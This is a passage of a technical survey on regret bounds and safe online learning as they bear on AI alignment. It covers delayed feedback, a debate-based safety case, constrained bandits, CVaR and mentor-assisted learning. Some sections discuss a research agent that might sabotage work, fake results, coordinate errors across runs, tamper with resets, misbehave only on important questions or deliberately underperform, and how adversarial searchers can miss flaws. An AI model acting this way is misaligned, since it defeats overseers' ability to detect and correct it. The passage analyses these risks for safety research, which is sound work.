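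The delay adds less regret than Christiano's formula suggests. *Universal Online Convex Optimization With Delayed Feedback* (Qiu, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) reports that √T is the best possible rate for convex losses with immediate feedback, and that the known bound with delays is about √(T + total delay). A latency of k makes the total delay about (k − 1)T, so the regret is of order ρ√(kT) instead of ρk√T. The textbook *Online Learning* (2019) gives the same rate for a constant delay.

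### What the bound is worth at a help desk

Suppose the help desk sends 10,000 replies a day and retrains once a day, so k is 10,000. The worst possible reply costs $20 more than the best. After 400 days, the help desk has sent 4 million replies. The table leaves out constants.

| Case | Possible damage before retraining, ρk | ρk√T | ρ√(kT) | Worst possible total, ρT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ρ = $20, daily retraining | $200,000 | $400 million | $4 million | $80 million |
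| ρ = $20, retraining every 100 replies | $2,000 | $4 million | $400,000 | $80 million |
| ρ = $10 million, daily retraining | $100 billion | $200 trillion | $2 trillion | $40 trillion |

With daily retraining, the bound from Christiano's formula stays above the worst possible total loss for about 27 years, until T exceeds k². The sharper formula limits the average loss to about $1 per reply, or to 10 cents with retraining every 100 replies.

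In the last row, a single reply can destroy a customer's business. Even the sharper bound allows an average loss of $500,000 per reply, and a day of bad replies could cost $100 billion before any retraining. The setting is low-stakes only if ρk is small compared with everything at stake.

### The step to neural networks

Nobody has proved a bound of this kind for the networks that developers train, because their losses are not convex in the parameters. The nearest results cover extremely wide networks. *Provable Regret Bounds for Deep Online Learning and Control* (Chen, Minasyan and colleagues, 2021) proves a √T bound for fully connected networks whose parameters stay close to their random starting values. There, a very wide network is almost a linear function of its parameters, so the losses are nearly convex and the standard proof works with a small added error. But the required width grows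 as the 36th power of n, the number of inputs for which the network must be able to fit arbitrary outputs. For n = 10, that is 10³⁶ units per layer, ignoring constant factors.

Christiano accepts that extending the argument to real networks is a conjecture, and he gives a heuristic argument for it. If training can't find the best parameters, this holds back aligned and unaligned models alike, so the fair comparator is the best model that training can find. Any satisfactory alignment method must also come with an explanation of why an aligned model is not much harder to find than an unaligned one. He thought the experiments known at the time broadly fitted the theory, and he was prepared to change his mind if later ones did not.

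Some later experiments raise the problem that networks can lose plasticity, meaning they learn new material less well after long training. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) trained language models of 5 million to 314 million parameters by repeatedly cycling through eight languages. After each cycle, they trained a copy on Vietnamese and measured how quickly it learned. All the models eventually got worse at this. The decline began after the first cycle for the 5-million-parameter model and only after the seventh for an 83-million-parameter model. The decline also appeared when the mix of languages stayed constant.

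Larger models lost plasticity later, though the delay grew more slowly than model size. How much this loss matters in practice probably depends on how suddenly the world changes. In *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, Liu and Mou (2026) replaced abrupt task switches with gradual ones and found much less plasticity loss. A developer could also start again from a fresh model, but this takes longer than an ordinary update and so increases k.

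Vanessa Kosoy, who works on a mathematical theory of alignment, takes a stronger position than Christiano and holds that any reasonable reinforcement learning algorithm must have vanishing Bayesian regret for some natural prior. A prior assigns a probability to each environment the learner might face, and Bayesian regret is the average regret over those environments, weighted by the prior. On this view, deep reinforcement learning already meets this condition, but theorists don't yet know how to describe the right prior or the rate of convergence.

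This is a plausible account of what "learning" means, since we would hardly call an algorithm reasonable if it never improved in the environments it was built for. But it is partly a definition, and a developer can't use it to determine whether a particular network has the property. Without a known rate, a developer also can't use it to estimate regret after a finite number of rounds. Suppose losses lie between 0 and 1 and Bayesian regret has fallen to 0.001 per round. The real environment could still be one with a prior probability of 0.001 in which the learner fails completely.

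Kosoy also stresses that no algorithm can have vanishing regret for every prior. If a ruinous first action looks like any other, as in Arora and colleagues' example, no learner can be sure of avoiding it or can recover after taking it. The natural prior therefore has to exclude most such traps, or the learner needs advice from someone who knows where they are. A later section covers such advice.

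### Regret that falls due after deployment

In an online discussion of Christiano's ideas, Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes on AI alignment, asked what a regret bound guarantees once training is over. A bound of 2√T, for example, allows 2,000 errors over a million rounds. If the learner made only 1,000 errors in those rounds, it can get the next 1,000 answers wrong and still satisfy the bound, and a learner that made fewer could get even more wrong in a row.

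Dai had first suggested that a developer might use training to incur all the regret that the bound allows, so that little could remain for deployment. Christiano called this infeasible because the developer would have to know the exact bound and find every mistake the model could make.

Christiano's main reply was that only average performance needs a guarantee. For any sequence of questions, the learner's average performance will be at most slightly worse than that of the best model in the comparison class. A thousand bad answers in a row are possible, but they would be a tiny fraction of the run. This answers the objection in a low-stakes setting such as the help desk, where a thousand bad replies at $20 each cost $20,000.

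Dai then asked what happens if the errors come when people can no longer supply feedback fast enough. A developer might have to either slow the system down and lose to competitors or let it continue without correction. Christiano agreed that the system could incur regret at any time after deployment and would then need more oversight and training data. He was still fairly optimistic that people's role could be reduced to answering small, simple questions or eliminated.

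In the formula, k is large when feedback is slow. If a system makes a million decisions an hour and people need a day to judge them, k is 24 million, and at $20 per decision, $480 million is at risk before the first correction. If feedback stops with T′ decisions left, the only limit on their cost is the trivial one, ρT′.

### Turning a good average into a worst-case test

Christiano also proposed a way to get worst-case assurance from average performance, in which one AI system searches for inputs that make another model behave dangerously. If the searcher has a 10% failure rate, 10% of its searches miss an existing flaw. This does not mean that the tested model is dangerous on 10% of inputs. One successful search is enough to reveal the danger, and if failures are independent, six searches in a row all miss an existing flaw only once in a million cases.

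Dai objected that the searcher might do well on nearly every model except the one the developer is about to use. Christiano's answer was to devote about half of the searcher's training tasks to testing that model, so that a searcher that failed on it could not have a good average. Once a model seems safe, the developer can also freeze it and continue the search for much longer.

This answer is better than it may appear, because regret bounds do not assume independent errors. If the searcher has 1,000 units of regret left and some model in its comparison class would succeed every time, 1,001 searches must include roughly one success, however strongly the errors are correlated.

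However, the argument requires a correct score after each search. When a search finds nothing, someone has to know whether there was a flaw to find. Otherwise, a searcher that misses a flaw gets a perfect score, and its measured regret stays at zero. Measured regret also stays at zero if no model in the comparison class can find the flaw.

Without correct scores, repetition helps only to the extent that the errors are independent. Suppose again that a single search misses 10% of flaws, but that 1% of all flaws are invisible to every search. After six searches, the chance of missing a flaw is still about 1%, ten thousand times what it would be if the errors were independent. Such blind spots are realistic, since about half of the models' shortfall in the tests described in the previous section came from questions that a model got wrong on every try. A developer can plant known flaws to check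 the searcher's scores, but this shows only how well the searcher finds the kinds of flaws people thought to plant.

### Disaster in small steps

Christiano points out that low stakes alone do not make a system safe. In a society with so many safeguards that any big change takes thousands of small steps over thousands of days, no single decision matters much. But if people can't understand what the AI systems are doing, things can still go badly wrong one small step at a time.

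Suppose each of 1,000 decisions does 0.1% of the damage. Then ρ is small and the regret bound applies, provided the feedback counts the 0.1% each time. If people judge every step to be harmless, retraining has nothing to correct and may reinforce the pattern. More frequent retraining doesn't help, because the judgments are wrong, as they were with the misled raters in an earlier section.

The case is different if a disaster takes 1,000 steps and only the last one does harm. U_t assumes aligned behavior afterward, and an aligned system would stop before the last step, so the first 999 steps cause no loss. The last step causes the entire loss, so ρ is the size of the whole disaster and the setting was never low-stakes.

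Nobody can calculate U_t exactly, because some effects of a decision take years to appear. Christiano therefore asks only that the system do as well as an aligned one according to the best expectations available at the time. Someone still has to form those expectations, and the work may be too complex for people to judge.

### A safety case built on debate

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) try to supply those judgments in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe for a particular use. Theirs concerns an AI agent that does AI research inside a company and might sabotage that research, for instance by faking results. The agent works in a data center with no outside connection, perhaps for 12 hours at a time, then sends back a research paper. The company resets the data center after each run.

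Training is a debate between two AI systems. One breaks its answer into smaller claims, the other estimates how likely each claim is to be true, and a simulated human judge decides a claim at the end of the chain. The hope is that honesty is the best strategy for both. During deployment, debates continue to evaluate every action the agent takes, and the company retrains the agent every k steps. The company uses a finished paper only if it passes all n further debates.

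The argument rests on four claims:

- Training has brought the agent close to the best strategy in the debate game.
- An agent that plays this well gives wrong answers in at most a small fraction ε′ of cases.
- Online training keeps the error rate during deployment below a slightly higher limit, ε.
- Errors at that rate cannot add up to an unacceptable outcome.

In a footnote, Buhl and colleagues give a version of Christiano's bound that allows for errors in the debates:

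O(ρk√T + ρε′T)

The second term grows in proportion to T, so the average loss no longer goes to zero. If the help desk used this method with ε′ = 1%, the term would add 20 cents per reply for as long as the system ran. With retraining every 100 replies, the term would exceed the sharper statistical term, ρ√(kT), after a million replies.

The low-stakes argument treats the remaining errors as worst-case rather than random: each does as much harm as possible, and the agent may coordinate them. Safety then depends on Z, the smallest number of bad actions that could sabotage a research project. If a run involves 10,000 actions and the error rate ε is 0.1%, the expected number of bad actions is ten, and the run is safe if Z is comfortably higher.

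Dai's objection applies here too. Over 100 runs, an average error rate of 0.1% permits 1,000 bad actions, and all of them could occur in one run. The resets are meant to stop coordination across runs, but Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that the agent might interfere with the resets, or coordinate without communicating because every run uses the same underlying system. An agent might also recognize an especially important question from its content and misbehave only then. The n debates on the final paper give little extra protection if the same argument misleads the judge every time.

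*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticizes alignment safety cases in general for focusing on justifications made after development, whereas safety-critical industries use safety cases to manage hazards throughout a system's life. The debate proposal partly answers this criticism because it relies on training that never stops. Its evidence must therefore include proof that the company follows the protocol, and Buhl and colleagues suggest regular outside verification.

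They acknowledge that an agent might deliberately avoid trying strategies that training would reward, and that there is no reliable way yet to rule this out. They also require the simulated judges to be free of large systematic errors, and expect this to be one of the hardest parts. They conclude that the argument "is not strong with current techniques".

Even a completed version would cover only low-stakes uses. When a few errors can cause great harm, retraining comes too late, and being right most of the time is no longer enough. Buhl and colleagues expect this to be true of the most dangerous superhuman systems, although they think early, carefully confined ones could do valuable alignment research under low-stakes conditions. For high-stakes uses, one of their ideas is to debate candidate actions before the agent carries any out. This would catch some errors in time, but they do not expect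 it to be enough on its own, because a few bad actions could still get through.

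## Limits on each round and on the worst cases

For high-stakes uses, theorists have proposed several ways to let a learner keep experimenting while limiting the harm it does. Some limit a running total, while others limit each round, the number of serious errors, or the worst outcomes of each policy. The protection they give depends on what they limit.

### Staying close to a trusted baseline

A new system usually replaces an old one that worked acceptably. *Conservative Dueling Bandits* (Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee, 2026) requires the learner to do nearly as well as the old system from the first round onward. If the help desk had a standard reply, for instance, the learner would have to stay close to that reply's quality while testing others.

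Deb and colleagues score each arm by its probability of beating the best arm available in that round. The best arm scores 1/2, and all others score between 0 and 1/2. If s_i(a) is the score of arm a in round i, x_i and y_i are the arms in the duel, and b_i is the baseline arm, the constraint after every round t is

sum over i ≤ t of max{s_i(x_i), s_i(y_i)} ≥ (1 − α) · sum over i ≤ t of s_i(b_i)

With α = 0.05, the learner's running total must never fall below 95% of the baseline's.

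Algorithms with such constraints already existed for numerical rewards. They keep a budget of permitted losses and play the baseline whenever the budget might run out. This approach fails for duels for two reasons. First, the usual safety test needs a lower bound on the total reward, but comparisons don't determine the absolute level of the scores. Deb and colleagues give an example in which a learner using that test has regret proportional to T. Second, a duel between the baseline and itself is a coin flip, so a learner that falls back on the baseline stops learning.

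Their algorithm for linear scores, MaxInP-BC, keeps a set of promising arms, which are those that the data have not yet shown to be worse than some other arm. It calculates a number c such that, with high probability, every promising arm is within c points of the best. Because the slope of the logistic curve is at most 1/4, any promising arm then scores at least 1/2 − c/4. The algorithm proposes the pair of promising arms whose difference in score is most uncertain, and shows it only if the budget stays at or above zero after adding

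1/2 − c/4 − (1 − α) · s(baseline)

Otherwise the algorithm shows the baseline and the promising arm that is most informative to compare with it, and adds α · s(baseline) to the budget. If the baseline scores 0.4 and α is 0.05, an algorithm with an empty budget shows its proposed pair only when c is at most 0.48, and each fallback round adds 0.02 to the budget.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the constraint holds after every round and average regret is at most of order

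κd√T + κ²d²Δ/(α²s²)

Here κ is again 1 divided by the smallest slope, Δ is the largest gap in points between the best arm and the baseline, and s is the baseline's lowest score. The second term is the extra regret from the constraint, and it doesn't grow with T because the number of fallback rounds is finite. But with ten features, κ = 22,000 and the values above, the bound on that number is about 10¹⁴, ignoring constants and logarithms. For any shorter run, the theorem doesn't rule out the algorithm falling back in every round.

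The learner must also know the baseline's score, or at least bounds on it. This means knowing how often the old reply would beat the best reply before finding out which reply is best. A second algorithm, BTIGW-BC, handles more general score functions by predicting duel outcomes with an online regression method. It satisfies the same constraint, and its regret is sublinear whenever the regression method's regret is sublinear.

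In simulations with 50 arms and 10,000 rounds, an unconstrained algorithm's running total dropped to 83.9% of the baseline's and stayed below the required 95% for about the first 100 rounds. MaxInP-BC never fell below 99.1%, but its regret was 1.39 times the unconstrained algorithm's. Always showing the baseline produced 3.5 times the regret of MaxInP-BC. For the general algorithm, with a stricter α of 0.02, the safety constraint raised regret more, to 2.69 times the unconstrained level.

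These percentages are averages over 50 runs, so they don't establish that every run satisfied the constraint. The theorem also doesn't cover the version of MaxInP-BC that Deb and colleagues tested, because they shrank its confidence bounds to 5% of the size the theorem requires.

### What the baseline constraint allows

A learner's running total can look good even when its latest rounds are terrible. Suppose α = 0.05, so the learner's total must stay at or above 95% of the baseline's. If the baseline scores 1 per round and the learner has matched it for 1,000 rounds, the learner can then score 0 for 52 rounds in a row, because 1,000 is still more than 95% of 1,052. In general, every 19 rounds at the baseline's level allow one round with a score of 0. Scores in duels never reach 1, but only the ratio matters here.

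A learner that has done better than the baseline can fail for even longer. The table shows how many consecutive rounds the learner can then score practically zero without violating the constraint, given a baseline score of 0.4.

| Record so far | Worthless rounds permitted |
|---|---|
| 1,000 rounds at the baseline's level | 52 |
| 1,000 rounds with the best arm | 315 |
| 1 million rounds at the baseline's level | 52,631 |
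| 1 million rounds with the best arm | 315,789 |

The allowance grows in proportion to the length of the good record, whereas sublinear regret at least forces the fraction of such rounds toward zero. The constraint is therefore most useful early in learning, when the record is short and when the unconstrained algorithm did worst in the simulations.

The constraint also shares a weakness with weak regret, since it counts only the better arm of each duel. Any pair that includes the baseline satisfies it, whatever the other arm is. Deb and colleagues chose this rule so that the algorithm could pick the baseline's partner for the information it provides. But a learner could therefore show a lethal drug dose beside a safe one in every round without violating the constraint.

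The algorithms limit the choice of partner somewhat more than the constraint requires. MaxInP-BC takes the partner from the promising arms, so it stops showing an arm once the data prove it inferior. But in the first round there are no data, so every arm counts as promising. If the algorithm falls back to the baseline in that round, it pairs the baseline with the arm whose features differ most from the baseline's. BTIGW-BC draws the partner at random. Arms with lower predicted scores get lower probabilities, but every arm always has some chance of being drawn.

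A bad arm and a disastrous one also get nearly the same score, because both almost always lose to the best arm. When the baseline scores 0.4, showing two arms of either kind uses about 0.37 or 0.38 of the budget. Even the most harmful pair therefore uses no more of the budget than 19 rounds with the baseline add. Deb and colleagues leave open a stricter version in which every pair would have to meet the baseline's level.

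### Constraints that hold in every round

Such strict limits already exist for bandits with numerical losses. *Linear Stochastic Bandits Under Safety Constraints* (Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis, 2019) represents each action as a list of features x. The action's expected loss is a weighted sum of these features, with unknown weights μ. The action is safe if a related sum, μᵀBx, is at most c. The learner knows the matrix B and the limit c but not μ, so at first it cannot tell exactly which actions are safe.

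The weight vector μ is known to have length at most S, so every action for which Bx has length at most c/S is safe, whatever μ is. The algorithm, Safe-LUCB, begins by choosing at random among these actions. It uses the observed losses to build a confidence set for μ, and from then on permits only actions that would be safe under every μ in the set. Among the permitted actions, it picks the one with the lowest plausible loss.

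A simplified drug trial illustrates how the permitted set expands. Suppose side effects rise in proportion to the dose, at an unknown rate of at most 2 units per milligram, and the limit is 4 units. Doses up to 2 milligrams are safe without any data. If trials at those doses establish that the rate is between 0.4 and 0.6, the learner can permit doses up to about 6.6 milligrams without having given anyone an unsafe dose.

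The confidence set contains the true μ in all rounds at once with probability at least 1 − δ, so the chance of even one violation in the whole run is at most δ. This is a much stronger guarantee than a limit on a running total. It can be strengthened further without widening the confidence set much, because the set's width depends on δ only through √log(1/δ). Lowering δ from 1% to one in a billion makes the set at most about twice as wide.

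Regret under a safety limit depends on where the best safe action lies. If it is inside the limit by a margin that the learner knows, the regret bound is of order √T. If it lies exactly on the limit, the learner has difficulty confirming that it is safe, and the bound rises to order T^(2/3). Over a million rounds, ignoring other factors, the bound is 10,000 instead of 1,000.

All of this depends on a known set of safe actions from which the learner can generalize. *Interactively Learning Preference Constraints in Linear Bandits* (Lindner, Tschiatschek and colleagues, 2022) points out that safe exploration of this kind needs a convex and compact set of arms, roughly a continuous range without gaps. A help desk with separately written replies has no such range. It may know that its old reply is safe, but sending that reply repeatedly reveals nothing about whether a new one would erase customers'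 files. A language model could use refusing to answer as a safe starting action, but that would be just as uninformative.

The linear model also has to be right. If side effects rose steadily up to 5 milligrams and then jumped, data from low doses would make 6 milligrams look safe. The limit applies to a fixed property of the action, such as its average side effects, so an individual patient can still have a much worse reaction.

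Lindner and colleagues study an easier case in which the learner may violate the constraint while learning, as when a manufacturer tests driving software in a simulator. Only the final choice has to be safe. If the arms have d features, finding that choice takes on the order of d/m² trials in the worst case, where m is the smallest distance between any arm and the constraint's limit. With ten features and a distance of 0.1, that is on the order of 1,000 trials.

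The driving example also illustrates how a large loss assigned to catastrophes can be enough in one situation and too small in another. One controller received a penalty for getting too close to other cars, while another had to obey the same rule as a constraint. When three vehicles blocked the road, the penalized controller tried to drive through them to keep its speed, and the constrained one stopped.

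### Counting errors of every size

Without a known safe set, a developer might settle for limiting how many serious errors the learner ever makes. Let N_ε be the number of rounds, in a run of unlimited length, in which the learner's expected shortfall exceeds ε. A PAC guarantee (for "probably approximately correct") limits N_ε for one chosen value of ε. It allows the learner to fall short by ε/2 forever. Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill (2017), in *Unifying PAC and Regret*, propose a stronger criterion, Uniform-PAC, which requires that with probability at least 1 − δ,

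N_ε ≤ F(1/ε, log(1/δ)) for every ε > 0 at once

where F is a polynomial that also depends on the size of the problem. Suppose losses lie between 0 and 1 and F is 100/ε². Then at most 10,000 rounds have a shortfall above 0.1 and at most 400 have one above 0.5, however long the learner runs.

Such a guarantee implies a regret bound, by the sorting argument that gave √T in the GINOP proof. The k-th largest shortfall is at most 10/√k, so the shortfalls over T rounds add up to less than 20√T.

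A regret bound doesn't imply Uniform-PAC. The help-desk learner that sends the worst draft in every square-numbered round has regret of order √T but makes infinitely many 2-point errors. Dann and colleagues prove that the same can happen under any high-probability regret bound that grows without limit. They note that regret doesn't distinguish a few severe complications of a drug treatment from many minor side effects.

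They also prove that no algorithm can combine a finite limit on errors, for small ε, with sublinear expected regret on every problem. To make only finitely many errors, a learner must eventually give up on an arm that looks worse. With some probability, that arm is actually the best, and the learner then loses a fixed amount in every later round. Uniform-PAC allows this failure with probability up to δ.

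The Uniform-PAC bound limits catastrophes better than the regret bound does. In the earlier example, a regret bound of 10L√T allowed 10√T catastrophes of size L, a number that grows with T. Rescaled to losses of up to L, the Uniform-PAC bound is 100L²/ε², which allows about 100 rounds in total with a shortfall close to L, whatever the values of L and T.

The improvement is much smaller for rare disasters, because N_ε counts shortfalls in expected reward. If a response causes a loss of L once in a million uses, its expected shortfall is L/10⁶. The same bound permits 10¹⁴ uses of that response, which would cause about 100 million disasters.

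Uniform-PAC also doesn't limit when errors occur, so the learner may still make a terrible choice in a very late round (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024). Their criterion, from *Uniform Last-Iterate Guarantee for Bandits and Reinforcement Learning*, limits the shortfall in each round t by a function that shrinks at a rate of up to about 1/√t, and they prove that no algorithm can guarantee a faster rate on every problem.

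Elimination algorithms, which permanently drop an arm once the data show it to be worse, can achieve this. For K arms with rewards between 0 and 1, the limit in round t is of order

√(K · log(Kt/δ) / t)

With ten arms and δ = 1%, this limit is about 0.014 in round one million, ignoring constants. Optimistic algorithms can't guarantee a limit that shrinks at close to this rate, even when their regret is very low. Liu and colleagues prove this for learners that observe rewards, but it is still a reason to prefer elimination where late mistakes would do serious harm.

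In the same example, however, the limit is above 1 for roughly the first 120 rounds, so it rules out nothing while the algorithm is trying the arms. Eliminating a dangerous arm can prevent further harm, but the learner has to try that arm at least once to discover the danger.

### The average of the worst cases

The criteria so far judge an arm by its expected reward or by how often it wins. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) judges it by the average outcome within the worst fraction α of cases. Wang, Kallus and Sun (2023), in *Near-Minimax-Optimal Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with CVaR*, use the standard definition for a random reward X:

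CVaR_α(X) = largest value over b of [ b − E[max(b − X, 0)] / α ]

Suppose a response is worth 1 with probability 99.9% and −100 otherwise. Its mean is 0.899, which looks good. The worst 1% of cases consist of the 0.1% worth −100 and another 0.9% worth 1, so the 1% CVaR is

(0.001 × (−100) + 0.009 × 1) / 0.01 = −9.1

The formula gives the same result at b = 1. (A common shortcut averages all outcomes at or below the 1% quantile, but that quantile is 1 here, so it averages every outcome and gives 0.899.) A dull response that is always worth 0.5 has a lower mean but a much higher CVaR.

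The choice of α determines which disasters matter:

| Chance of −100 | Mean | 10% CVaR | 1% CVaR | 0.1% CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One in 1,000 | 0.899 | −0.01 | −9.1 | −100 |
| One in a million | 0.9999 | 0.999 | 0.990 | 0.899 |

If the disaster is rarer than α, using CVaR has the same effect here as multiplying the disaster's loss by 1/α. With α at 1%, the loss counts 100 times as much, which is still too little to make a one-in-a-million disaster noticeable.

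Greater caution also requires more data. Wang and colleagues define CVaR regret as the gap between the best achievable CVaR and that of the learner's choice, summed over all episodes. For A arms and K episodes, they prove that every algorithm has regret of at least order √(AK/α) on some problem, and they give an algorithm that matches this up to logarithmic factors. With ten arms and a million episodes, √(AK/α) is about 3,200 at α = 1, where CVaR is the mean, and about 32,000 at α = 1%. The bound grows as α shrinks because a small change in the probability of a bad outcome changes CVaR by 1/α times as much but is still hard to detect.

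### CVaR from comparisons

Chen, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Efficient Iterated CVaR Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation and Human Feedback*, prove the first regret bound for risk-sensitive RLHF. Their learner considers the worst fraction α of possible developments at every step of an episode. For an episode of H steps, the bound contains the factor

√(1/α^(H+1))

With α = 10% and ten steps, this is about 316,000. Exponential growth of this kind is provably unavoidable in general, even for a learner that knows the rewards. Taking the worst tenth of the worst tenth, and so on for ten steps, leaves events too rare to learn about.

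Applying CVaR once, to the total reward of the episode, avoids this growth. *RA-PbRL* (2024) covers risk measures of both kinds, but it assumes honest labels. Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, drop that assumption. In each of K episodes, a rater compares what the learner did with a fixed reference, and an adversary may flip up to C of the labels. For linear rewards and an environment whose dynamics the learner knows, the main terms of their high-probability bound are

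κd · [ √(K/α) + C/α ]

Corrupted labels do more damage than random noise because CVaR gives the worst outcomes up to 1/α times their normal weight. An adversary can concentrate its flips on those outcomes, so the effect of the flips can grow by a factor of 1/α. Random errors are spread over many episodes, and because the total weight is fixed, their effect grows by a factor of only 1/√α. With a million episodes and 1,000 flipped labels, both terms in brackets are 1,000 at α = 1. At α = 1%, the noise term is 10,000 and the corruption term is 100,000. A more cautious criterion therefore depends more on correct labels for the rarest and worst cases.

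Their algorithm, like that of Shi and colleagues, gives less weight to comparisons it is still uncertain about and needs a valid limit on the corruption in advance. When the learner must also learn how its environment behaves, the bound has an extra term proportional to 1/α. An error of 0.001 in the probability of a bad outcome can change the 1% CVaR (α = 0.01) by 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Ni and Lai tested the method on a small simulated problem with nine policies, 20 flipped labels, α = 20% and 6,000 episodes. With known dynamics, total regret was about 2,600 to 2,700 under four kinds of attack, compared with 5,400 to 5,500 for the same method without the weights. A version with no correction for corruption sometimes had lower regret, but with 80 flipped labels its confidence set excluded the truth at some point in every run.

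### Risk-averse training of language models

Experiments with language models have used CVaR as a training objective but have not measured regret. In *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025) object to methods that limit only the expected harm of a model's output, because very safe responses can then offset very harmful ones. Their method begins with ordinary RLHF and gradually restricts training to the lowest-scoring part of each batch. They trained GPT-2 and GPT-J, two older open models, to complete film reviews positively and online comments without toxicity. With GPT-2, risk-averse training beat ordinary RLHF, most clearly on the most negative prompts.

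Some of this improvement may be superficial. In one example, a review has just called a film awful and its plot stupid. The risk-averse model continues the review by calling the acting fantastic and saying the reviewer would watch the film over and over. This continuation contradicts the text before it, but the scoring model rates it at 0.69, compared with −1.50 for ordinary RLHF.

*Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same method to Pythia-70M, which has only 70 million parameters, at several levels of α. The table compares a cautious version with one trained on nearly the whole range of responses. Higher scores are better.

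| Task and cases scored | Trained at α = 10% | Trained at α = 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness, worst 20% | 8.48 | 5.57 |
| Harmlessness, worst 80% | 9.14 | 8.74 |
| Positive reviews, worst 20% | 0.66 | 0.29 |
| Positive reviews, worst 80% | 0.79 | 0.89 |

Caution improved the worst cases on both tasks. It seems to have lowered the broader average on film reviews, although those scores varied by about 0.25 between runs. It did not lower the broader average on harmlessness. Liu and colleagues also trained a single model that takes α as an input, so a developer can choose the degree of caution when using it. Its results were close to those of models trained separately for each level.

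Responses in the worst 10% or 20% are still very common. Directly estimating the average score of the worst one in a million would require millions of responses to each prompt and a scoring model that can detect any disastrous ones. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their scoring models are imperfect substitutes for human judgment.

### CVaR regret is still a sum

CVaR regret is based on each policy's worst outcomes but is summed over all episodes. Whether it detects a disaster depends on where the randomness comes from.

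Suppose the best policy always earns 1 and a harmful policy always earns −100. A learner chooses the harmful policy in 1,000 of a million episodes and the best one in the rest. Each policy's outcome is certain, so its CVaR equals its mean. Each harmful episode therefore adds 101 to both kinds of regret, for a total of 101,000, or about 0.1 per episode. If the number of harmful episodes grows as √K, CVaR regret is sublinear for every α.

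Now suppose the learner uses one randomized policy throughout, which causes the same harm with probability 0.001 in each episode. The expected number of disasters is again 1,000, and ordinary regret is again 101,000 on average. But the policy's 1% CVaR is −9.1, so each episode adds 10.1 to the CVaR regret, for a total of 10.1 million. The second learner's CVaR regret is a hundred times the first's, although both harm the same number of people on average.

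A bound on CVaR regret discourages policies that carry a constant risk of disaster, but it still allows the learner to occasionally try a policy that is certain to cause one.

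## Asking for help instead of learning from irreparable mistakes

A learner that can judge an action only by trying it cannot be sure of avoiding a fatal one. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives an example with two actions. The agent earns 1 point per round as long as it chooses action a, but once it chooses action b, it earns nothing ever again. In a second world, the effects are swapped. The agent cannot tell the two worlds apart before its first choice, so in at least one of them it loses on average at least about 500,000 points over a million rounds. A third, harmless action worth half a point would let the agent survive, but an agent that always chose it would earn half a point less per round than the best action would give.

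Most regret bounds either rule out such traps by assumption or treat the consequences of past mistakes as given. Kosoy observes that algorithms designed for sublinear regret of the second kind eventually enter every trap they encounter, because they have to explore. To avoid traps, an agent needs information from someone who already knows what is safe. In most of the proposals below, that person is a mentor whom the agent can ask what to do.

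### Regret as a chance of catastrophe

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, change what regret measures. In each round t, the agent sees an input x_t, such as a customer's complaint or a patient's scan, and chooses an action y_t. The payoff μ_t(x_t, y_t) is the probability that this action does not cause a catastrophe, given that none has happened before. The product of all the payoffs is therefore the probability of getting through the whole run without a catastrophe. If m_t is the action the mentor would take, then

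regret = [μ_1(x_1, m_1) × … × μ_T(x_T, m_T)] − [μ_1(x_1, y_1) × … × μ_T(x_T, y_T)]

If the mentor would survive with probability 99% and the agent survives with probability 95%, the regret is 0.04. Regret cannot exceed 1 here, so a bound that grows with T, however slowly, eventually guarantees nothing. The goal is subconstant regret, meaning total regret that goes to zero as T grows. The number of queries to the mentor must also be sublinear in T, so that the agent gradually becomes self-sufficient.

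Within a single run, the chance that a catastrophe has already happened never falls. Subconstant regret means that total regret approaches zero when comparing runs with longer and longer planned lengths T. The designer sets the algorithm's parameters for a chosen T, and a larger T makes the agent more careful from the first round.

The agent never observes the payoffs, because in practice people see only whether a catastrophe happened and not how likely it was. The mentor's answers are its only source of information. To use an answer more than once, the agent relies on an assumption called local generalization. For any two inputs x and x′,

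|μ_t(x, mentor's action for x) − μ_t(x, mentor's action for x′)| ≤ L · (distance from x to x′)

If L is 1 and two inputs are 0.001 apart, copying the mentor's answer from one to the other changes the chance of a catastrophe by at most 0.001. The agent does not need to know L.

### Why occasional questions are not enough

These assumptions alone do not make the agent safe. Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove that for any algorithm that makes a sublinear number of queries, the worst-case expected regret goes to 1. So there are problems on which the mentor is perfectly safe and the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe.

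The proof uses two actions and inputs drawn at random between 0 and 1, a range it divides into equal sections. In each section, a coin flip determines which action is perfectly safe. The other action is harmless at the edges of the section and most dangerous in the middle, where its risk is as high as local generalization allows. The mentor's answer in one section therefore gives no information about the others.

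Suppose there are a million rounds and 10,000 sections, L is 1, and the agent asks 1,000 questions. In at least 9,000 sections it asks nothing and can only guess. It guesses wrong there about 450,000 times, with an average risk of 1 in 40,000 each time. These risks add up to about 11.25, so the agent's chance of survival is roughly e^(−11.25), or about one in 77,000. With 20,000 sections and 10,000 questions, its chance would still be only about 4%.

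The number of sections can be neither too large nor too small. With a million sections, each wrong guess would carry so little risk that an agent that always guessed wrong would survive more than 60% of the time. With only 1,000, the agent could ask about every one. But if the number of queries grows more slowly than T, then for large T there is always a number in between for which the agent fails, even if it knows L and sees the full list of inputs in advance.

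### An algorithm that asks about unfamiliar inputs

The proof works because the mentor's policy can be arbitrarily irregular. Plaut, Zhu and Russell therefore add the assumption that it belongs to a known class of policies simple enough to learn when mistakes are harmless. They allow two versions of this condition:

- The class has finite Littlestone dimension, which limits how many mistakes a good learner makes on any sequence of inputs.
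- The class has finite VC dimension, a weaker limit on how many patterns of answers the policies can produce, and the inputs are smooth. Smoothness means that no region of inputs is more than 1/σ times as likely as it would be under a uniform distribution.

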